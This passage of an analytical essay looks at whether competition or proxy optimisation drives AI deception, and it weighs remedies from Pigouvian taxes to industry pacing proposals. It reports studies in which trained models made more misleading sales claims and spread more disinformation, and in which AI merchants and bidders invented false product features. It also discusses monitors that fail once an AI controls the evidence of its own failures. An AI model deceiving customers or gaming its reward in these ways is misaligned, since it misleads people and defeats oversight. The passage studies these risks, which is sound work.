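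Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems before and after training. The table gives the share of messages with each problem under the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
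| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models behaved worse in nine of the ten comparisons, although they were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

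The percentage increases that El and Zou emphasize can reflect small changes in counts. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40%, but only from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024 products. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much more convincing. Results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misleading sales claims still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

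El and Zou attribute the increase in deception to competition, but their experiment is better evidence for proxy-optimization failure. Both competing messages came from the model they were training. A company with no rivals could do the same thing by showing customers two drafts of an advertisement and training its AI on the more popular one. In the experiment, the audience's approval was the proxy and the GPT-4o checks were an independent measure. Rivalry might make the problem worse, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no rival.

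### Which control would separate rivalry from approval?

An experiment could separate the effects of competition and training with four groups of sales models. Half the models would sell a product without competition, and half would compete against another seller's model. Within each half, the experimenters would test some models as they are and train the others on customers' reactions.

In every trained group, the model would write two drafts of each pitch and the experimenters would keep one. Without a rival seller, they would keep the draft that made more customers willing to buy. With a rival, they would test each draft against the rival's pitch and keep the one that won more customers. The trained groups would then get the same amount of training and the same strength of selection. A checker with the true product descriptions would count misleading pitches in all four groups. These invented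 numbers show what the results might look like per 1,000 pitches.

| | Untrained model | Model trained on customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| No other seller | 10 | 15 |
| A rival seller | 14 | 40 |

In this example, training alone adds 5 misleading pitches and a rival alone adds 4. If the two effects added up, the last group, which has both, would have 19. It has 40, so the other 21 come from the combination. If the last group had 15, rivals would have made no difference to a trained model. El and Zou's experiment corresponds roughly to the top row.

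Several studies cover the left-hand column, where models face rivals without further training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) has the closest design. It has each of 12 leading models run a business both alone and among competitors, so differences between models can't explain the result.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a simulated marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. AI merchants saw some of a product's true features and wrote a listing for it. They rarely invented features for distinctive products, but did so much more often when other merchants sold the same product. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the claims they added were false, despite an instruction to be honest. This is evidence that rivalry encourages false claims, though merchants selling near-identical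 products also have fewer true claims that would set them apart. Part of the pressure also came from prompts that told merchants to win or to match their rivals.

The buyers rewarded this behaviour. When Yang and colleagues showed AI buyers an honest listing and one with false features added, three of the four models chose the false one at least 95% of the time. Like the insurer in the clinic example, the buyers couldn't see the quality of what they were buying. Repeating the four-group experiment with buyers who know the truth would show whether rivalry still leads to deception when deception no longer wins sales.

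*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compares debates between AI models with and without a prompt that makes them competitive. The models exaggerated and became aggressive mostly when given the prompt. As in the marketplace, it's hard to tell whether they were responding to rivals or to being told to compete.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI bidders that competed for a client's work and could revise their strategies after seeing the results. With deception allowed, Qwen3-Max won 12% of contracts before revising its strategy and 56% after one revision, and it also made more false claims. This is closer to the bottom row, although the bidders rewrote their instructions and had no further training. Every bidder had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much the rival mattered. Before any revision, explicit permission to deceive led to more falsehoods but generally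 didn't help bidders win.

Even the four-group experiment would test only whether rivals make AI more deceptive, but Critch's story also requires people to continue after they know about the harm. To test that, experimenters could show each seller's human manager how many customers the seller's AI had misled and offer a more honest but less persuasive replacement. If managers accepted the replacement only when they had no rivals, competition would be preventing the correction. If they refused it with or without rivals, the reason might be the extra profit.

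### From simulated markets to an economy

All of these markets are small. GovSim has five agents, the July Arena round had three, and the marketplace tests had 30 merchants. Leading models also still run even a small business far less well than a skilled person would. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the solo vending test, more than five times Opus 5's average.

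More importantly, the sellers in these simulations always need customers who represent people and can't survive by selling only to other automated firms, so none of the simulations tests whether a production web could form. A test would need firms that can supply one another with everything they need, and an experimenter who gradually takes away the human customers' money. The simulations also don't let a company choose between a supervised AI and a faster one without check-ins, which is the decision the boards in Critch's story face.

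The proxy studies leave out the end of Christiano's story. The experimenters control the gold reward model and the checks on advertising claims, and the AI being tested cannot tamper with them. OpenAI could also restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. None of the studies tests what people would do if the AI controlled the evidence of its own failures, or if they no longer had an earlier system to restore.

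## Which remedies fit which story?

People have to change what an AI system gets rewarded for, or find out more about its effects, to prevent a proxy failure. Relieving competitive pressure requires changing what a firm loses by being careful. Few remedies do both, and some relieve one problem in a way that makes the other worse.

### Repairing the measure

A better objective is the obvious fix for the single clinic, where welfare would reach 25 if the operator could measure care and reward the AI for it too. But people can fix only the gaps they have noticed in an objective. In Christiano's 2021 story, they competently revise the objectives for years, and each new one covers the frauds they have found so far.

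An independent measure can reveal a gap between the AI's reward and patients' health that nobody suspected. The operator might have a doctor examine 20 patients a month and keep the results out of the reward. If the results were included and the AI could work out who the patients were, it would have a reason to give all the care to those 20 patients, and the operator would need a new independent measure. The operator will still be tempted to include them, because a figure that tracks health so well looks like the right target.

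People can also use AI to check AI. In one method, called debate, two systems argue over a proposal in front of a human judge and expose the flaws in each other's case. When Wei Dai asked why nobody in the 2021 story tries this, Christiano replied that developers in the story do train their systems with methods like it or better ones.

Another commenter asked why a security AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano thought people would catch any plan that an AI could explain to them. In the story, the plans that get through don't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every hidden problem, perhaps because they depend on interacting computer systems whose behaviour people can't work out. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than what he actually expects. He thought it more likely that AI would have time to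 help solve alignment before events became so hard to follow.

Better oversight wouldn't restrain the owners at the reservoir, who already know what they are doing to the water. It could still weaken competitive pressure elsewhere by making caution less of a disadvantage. A board that can check its automated chief executive's work in an hour loses less business than one that needs a week. Critch conceded that cheaper alignment would make companies less tempted to cut corners.

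A cruder option is to limit how far an AI can raise the metric. If the operator caps patient numbers at 8, welfare stays at 16 instead of falling to zero. A cap of 5 would leave it at 10, because the AI has no reason to spend the spare effort on care. The operator therefore needs to know roughly when adding patients starts to lower welfare, which is hard to learn without measuring care.

Suppose two clinics compete for a contract with an insurer that pays for numbers. A clinic that caps itself at 8 loses the whole contract to a rival at 10. If a regulator caps both at 8, they tie and still earn 50 each, so the limit costs them nothing, and welfare at each clinic is 16.

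### A charge for the harm done to others

Each firm at the reservoir expands because its owners receive the full 10 in gains but bear only 2 of the 16 in harm. The remaining 14 falls on the other seven groups of owners. An authority could charge a firm 14 each time it expands, which is called a Pigouvian tax. The firm's owners would then get 10 − 2 − 14 = −6, which is what the expansion is worth to everyone together. Each firm's AI would therefore recommend against expanding, without any agreement between the firms or any change to the AIs.

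Any charge above 8 would stop these eight firms. A charge of 14 makes sense because some expansions may be worth having. A firm that could earn 20 by expanding would do 4 more good than harm. A ban would stop that expansion, but after a charge of 14 the firm's owners would still be 4 better off, so they would go ahead.

If half of the harm falls on people who own no firm, each group of owners bears a harm of 1 from its own expansion and imposes 15 on others. A charge of 15 again leaves the owners with a net loss of 6 if they expand. Bargaining among these owners would fail because they had no reason to restrain one another, but a tax can still work.

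But how well the tax works depends on what the authority can measure. Suppose it can't measure harm to the water, so it charges firms that use metered water to expand. A firm can avoid the charge by spending 3 on an unmetered well, which draws on the same supply and does the same harm. The table returns to the case in which the owners bear all the harm, and counts any money the authority collects as part of the total.

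| | Owners' gain from their own expansion | Do all eight firms expand? | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 8 | Yes | −48 |
| Charge of 6 | 2 | Yes | −48 |
| Charge of 14 | −6 | No | 0 |
| Charge of 14, with unmetered wells | 5 | Yes | −72 |

In the last row, people are worse off than with no tax, because the firms do just as much harm and also pay for eight wells. But metered use hasn't risen, so an authority that trusted its meters would think the tax had worked. The remedy for competition has therefore created a proxy failure. A firm that can cheaply move its pumps to a country with no charge is in much the same position as one with a well.

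Liability works like a charge that a firm pays later, and only if someone proves the harm. Suppose the other owners can sue a firm for the 14. Expanding is still profitable if the chance of losing in court is below about 57%, since 57% of 14 is 8. If courts awarded triple damages, as they can in US antitrust cases, a chance of about 19% would be enough to deter the firm. But it could be difficult to prove which of eight firms ruined a shared water supply.

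In the slow versions of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the firms' cheap goods largely protect them from lawsuits. Liability works better in Christiano's 2021 story. Once new rules make drone attacks traceable, the cost of an attack feeds back into the training of every AI, and the attacks largely stop. But liability can only deter harm that people can detect and trace, and the final catastrophe does not appear in any report.

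### Agreements, standards and AI negotiators

The owners at the reservoir could also sign a binding agreement not to expand. If seven firms keep the agreement, the eighth gains 8 by breaking it, so the penalty has to be more than 8 and the others need a way to see who has expanded. As with a ban, the owners would have no reason to sign if half of the harm fell on outsiders.

Lawmakers can impose a shared minimum standard even on firms that wouldn't sign an agreement. If every clinic must provide at least 2 units of care, both clinics stop at 8 units on patient numbers and neither loses the contract. Someone still has to check the care itself, because if an inspector only counted forms signed by nurses, clinics could produce the forms without providing the care.

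Critch hoped that AI systems themselves could learn to make and keep such agreements. He described the task as mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested parties reach a good result. He worried that almost no one who studied extinction risk in technical terms also studied groups of interacting AI systems, and he praised *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a paper by Allan Dafoe and researchers at DeepMind, as an exception. He also thought researchers would need to find out what would convince the companies in each industry that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

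An AI that bargains well enough to negotiate a truce over the reservoir can also negotiate an agreement among the eight firms to raise all their prices. Some models in the vending-machine tests formed price cartels without any special training. Whether more cooperative AI helps people therefore depends on who takes part in the deal.

Antitrust law exists to stop such cartels, but it may also stop agreements on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter AI companies from cooperating even when the benefits are clear. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause in AI development is the hardest case. US courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn agreements to limit output whatever the justification.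 A pause is, in form, such an agreement, because the companies agree to stop developing and releasing products.

A public-safety defense might not succeed. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient towards AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation.

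The legal risk of coordinating depends on how companies do it. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until they could meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but there is little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement would be more effective but much riskier, because its commitments, checks and penalties would also be evidence of an unlawful deal. If each company instead signed a separate contract with a shared auditor, both the effectiveness and the risk would fall in between.

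The simplest solution is a law that requires the pause, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but Felstead considers this the least likely change in the near term. He doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Remedies that feed the other failure

Progress on intent alignment can encourage people to delegate too much. In the earlier example of an automated chief executive, each decision preserved 99.99% of the system's agreement with the board, and agreement fell to 74% after a month without a check-in. If researchers made the system ten times more reliable, so that each decision preserved 99.999%, agreement would fall only to 97% between monthly check-ins. But if the board responded by switching to yearly check-ins, agreement would fall to 69%, which is lower than before the improvement.

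Competition pushes boards towards the longer interval, because their rivals have the better system too. As before, the example assumes that errors build up.

Coordination can also spread a bad measure. Imagine ten towns with one clinic each. Nine of the clinics reward only patient numbers, while the tenth also rewards care. The nine end up with a welfare of zero and the tenth with 25, and anyone who compares them can see which is doing something right. If a national authority ends competition between the clinics but makes them all maximize patient numbers, all ten end up at zero and nobody has a better clinic to learn from.

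Protection against manipulation could have a similar effect on people's values. Christiano imagined automated systems that screen his messages and tell him what each one is meant to achieve. Wei Dai asked how these systems would distinguish a manipulator from a friend who had honestly changed his mind. If a filter compared each message with what the friend would normally say, it would treat sincere new opinions as suspicious, and moral progress would depend on what the filters let through. Christiano replied that he had a different kind of filter in mind.

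### Where should an extra researcher work?

Critch argued in 2021 that a new researcher worried about extinction should usually work on bargaining, cooperation and governance instead of intent alignment. Companies already have a commercial reason to make AI do what they want, so he expected them to fund alignment anyway. He would change his mind if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to align their AI. He didn't want existing alignment researchers to switch unless they were naturally interested in the other work.

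Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's own story try to align their systems and fail. He expected many more people to work on alignment eventually, but in 2021 there were so few that each made a large difference. Research fields are hard to expand quickly, and AI might advance too fast for people to start later. He thought alignment research was the easiest way to reduce how much companies lose by being careful, and he was sceptical of most of the technical work on coordination that Critch favoured.

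Kosoy tried to reconstruct Critch's argument. In her version, if making an AI more aligned always makes it less capable, competing companies will keep giving up alignment unless their AIs can strike deals not to. Companies would want AIs that can strike such deals, because the deals are profitable, so researchers would only need to work out how to build them. She thought the argument had merit, but that people with aligned AIs could have those AIs design the cooperative ones. Shulman agreed that AI could do this research once it was smart enough. He thought the earlier coordination problems, between people still developing AI, were more important.

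One reply was that leaders might not be able to tell whether their AI handled conflict well. Cooperation research could provide the simulated environments and other tools needed to test this before anyone relied on the AI. If so, some of the research has to come before leaders delegate to it.

Rohin Shah also leaned towards intent alignment for technical researchers, other things being equal, but he thought it mattered more which subject a person found interesting. Kosoy's proposal seems sound if alignment comes first. But if companies deploy powerful systems before anyone knows how to align them, people will have to arrange the cooperation themselves.

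### Can institutions keep watch indefinitely?

Sammy Martin, who co-wrote the comparison of takeover stories with Clarke, suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether "AI Safety via Constant Vigilance" is possible. He imagined AI systems that honestly pursue a slightly wrong goal, such as a complicated measure of profit or approval, and people who keep them in check with good monitoring, strong institutions and less competition. On his reading, Critch thought this would sometimes be more realistic than correcting the goal, while Christiano thought correcting the goal was nearly always easier.

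Vigilance has some precedent. Sociologists have studied high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. Critch agreed with the computer scientist Tom Dietterich that AI developers should learn from them. Like the robust processes that worried Critch, many of these organizations' routines keep working whoever is on duty, but they help prevent accidents.

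Martin took Christiano's 2021 story as a counterexample, because vigilance protects its characters only until the world changes faster than they can think of new things to check. An aircraft carrier's crew knows what a safe flight deck looks like, but by the end of the story people can't judge a factory for themselves.

The monitoring can also add to the problem. In a tightly coupled system, the parts depend on one another so closely that a fault in one can quickly spread. Critch noted that fixing problems in such a system often means coupling its parts still more tightly. Something like this happens in the 2021 story, where each safeguard depends on other automated safeguards and nobody can follow the whole arrangement.

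A fictional failure can suggest that speed matters a great deal, though it can't prove that vigilance won't work. Christiano's story takes about three years, but he guessed that the real change could take as long as 30, which would give institutions a much better chance. Slower development could therefore help against a proxy failure, although competition is the main obstacle to slowing down.

### Slowing the developers down

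By 2026, the coordination problem Shulman had in mind was in the news. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that would be safer if they all slowed down but expect to lose if they slow down alone. Agreement in principle hasn't been enough to solve this problem. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% thought AI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but, as Felstead notes, no company paused.

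In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The statement acknowledges that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. As quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but it doesn't call for a slowdown yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

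On 3 September, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California went further and called on all the leading companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted the framework to last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability, but their statement has no legal force.

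Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive made his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He cited the growing use of AI to build AI and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

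According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match that. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

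Embedded evaluators could help with both problems. They might notice that a system's results only look good, and they could confirm that a rival was keeping to an agreement. Managers also couldn't quietly skip their checks, although a company that volunteered for evaluation could presumably stop. The evaluators' findings would become less informative if developers trained models to satisfy the evaluators.

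The evaluators also have to be independent of the company they evaluate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions their independence, reporting that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It also objects that heavy regulation would protect established companies from new competitors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

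On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the companies signed together, a careful one has less reason to worry that it alone will pay for audits. But the accord is voluntary, and in the reservoir example each firm would gain 8 by breaking an agreement that had no penalty.

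In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then and took some voluntary steps towards the other principles. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents the five as a minimum.

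| Proposal | Effect on competition | Effect on bad measures | Who is bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Seeks tools for slowing down together | Could buy time to find them | Nobody |
| Legislators' statement, September | Asks companies to negotiate a common pace | Could buy time to find them | Nobody |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Proposes coordination between companies and countries | Evaluators could find them | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises on evaluators |
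| White House accord, September | Gives six companies the same commitments | Auditors could find them | Nobody legally |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Proposes legal limits on speed | Tests, audits and evaluators could find them | Nobody unless lawmakers act |

Amodei also hopes to use competition to spread responsible practices, an approach he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This approach could make a careful company more competitive instead of less. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

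The method also relies on a proxy, because it uses candidates' praise for a practice to judge how much they care about it. thezvi points out that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

These proposals all concern the companies that develop AI, whereas a production web would form among the companies that use it. A haulage firm that can replace its dispatchers with an existing model faces the same competition even if the next model is delayed. Governments would still have to set charges and standards for such firms, though slower development would give them more time to do so.
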